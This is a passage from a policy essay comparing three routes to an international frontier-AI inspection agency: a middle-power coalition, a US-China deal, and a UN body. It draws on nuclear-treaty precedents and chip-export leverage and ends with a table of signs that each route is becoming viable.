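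Willing states could begin immediately by training inspectors and rehearsing inspections in their own data centres. The larger powers could then join something that already worked. The IAEA began in a similar way, when the United States and seven other countries started drafting its Statute without the Soviet Union, which joined the negotiations later. But that group included the leading nuclear power from the start, while a coalition of middle powers would begin without the United States or China.

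An agency without the United States or China would inspect very little of the AI development that matters. It could also burden developers in its member countries, such as France's Mistral, while their much larger American and Chinese rivals carried on as before. And it might falsely reassure the public that someone was monitoring frontier AI.

The agency's power over foreign companies would come from their need to sell in its members' markets. If it included enough large markets, few laboratories could ignore a rule that only inspected models may be sold there, but the rule would not cover models that a company keeps for its own use.

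ASML offers much more leverage. The Dutch government, which signed the appeal, could in principle refuse to let the company supply chipmakers whose customers rejected inspections. But this would reduce the coalition's own access to chips, and ASML depends on American components. Trump would probably also retaliate. In August 2025 he threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American companies.

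A coalition without the United States or China could therefore provide a good testing service and a useful trial run for an agency. It could not do for frontier AI what the IAEA does for nuclear material unless its market was valuable enough that foreign companies would agree to inspections and their governments would allow them.

### A deal between the two, later open to others

The 2025 draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes starting with a coalition led by the United States and China, which other states would join. Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate for UN Secretary-General, also thinks the two countries must agree on AI's future, and Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China. The Trump administration has agreed to talks, but that does not amount to support for an agency. The Straits Times reported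 that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Two governments can agree faster than 193, and an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's frontier training. Each would also have a strong reason to insist on good inspections, because each suspects the other of cheating.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a close precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967, and other countries could sign the finished treaty less than a year later. The drafts left the article on inspections blank because the two could not yet agree on it, and the version they later added required inspections only of states without nuclear weapons. Developing countries could expect similarly unequal inspections from an AI treaty that Washington and Beijing wrote between themselves.

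The present contacts are also a long way from inspection. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but did not sign a treaty letting each inspect the other's missile bases until 1987. A 24-year wait is probably too long for AI. The US-China relationship also depends heavily on two leaders, one of whom leaves office in January 2029.

The United States has less to offer China than it once did. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it may buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own. He thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind. If he is right, access to better American chips could still persuade China to accept inspections, as in Belfield's scheme, but the offer will lose value as China catches up. Washington, however, is tightening its controls.

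The United States and China together would have more leverage over a company in a third country than any UN body would. A developer in France or the United Arab Emirates could hardly train a frontier model if both countries refused to sell it chips or rent it computing power. Neither would have as much leverage over the other's companies. If China withdrew, the United States could restore whatever restrictions it had lifted, but it could not force China to let inspectors back into a laboratory.

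### What would show that a route is opening

All three routes have produced many meetings and statements, but these are poor signs of progress because they require so little of governments. A step that gives someone access or attaches serious consequences to refusal would be better evidence.

| Route | Evidence that it is becoming viable | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Universal UN body | The General Assembly opens treaty negotiations that include verification, with American and Chinese support | Another declaration adopted without a vote |
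| Coalition | Members admit one another's inspectors to a data centre, or bar uninspected models from their markets | More signatures on the September appeal |
| Bilateral deal | The two governments publish a list of incidents they must report, or let each other's experts observe a safety test | Further rounds of dialogue without a text |

The coalition could produce its evidence soonest, because its members can inspect their own sites without anyone else's permission. The next opportunity for the bilateral route is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026. A public definition of an "AI incident" would be a small result, but it would be the first agreement on AI between the two governments that either could accuse the other of breaking.
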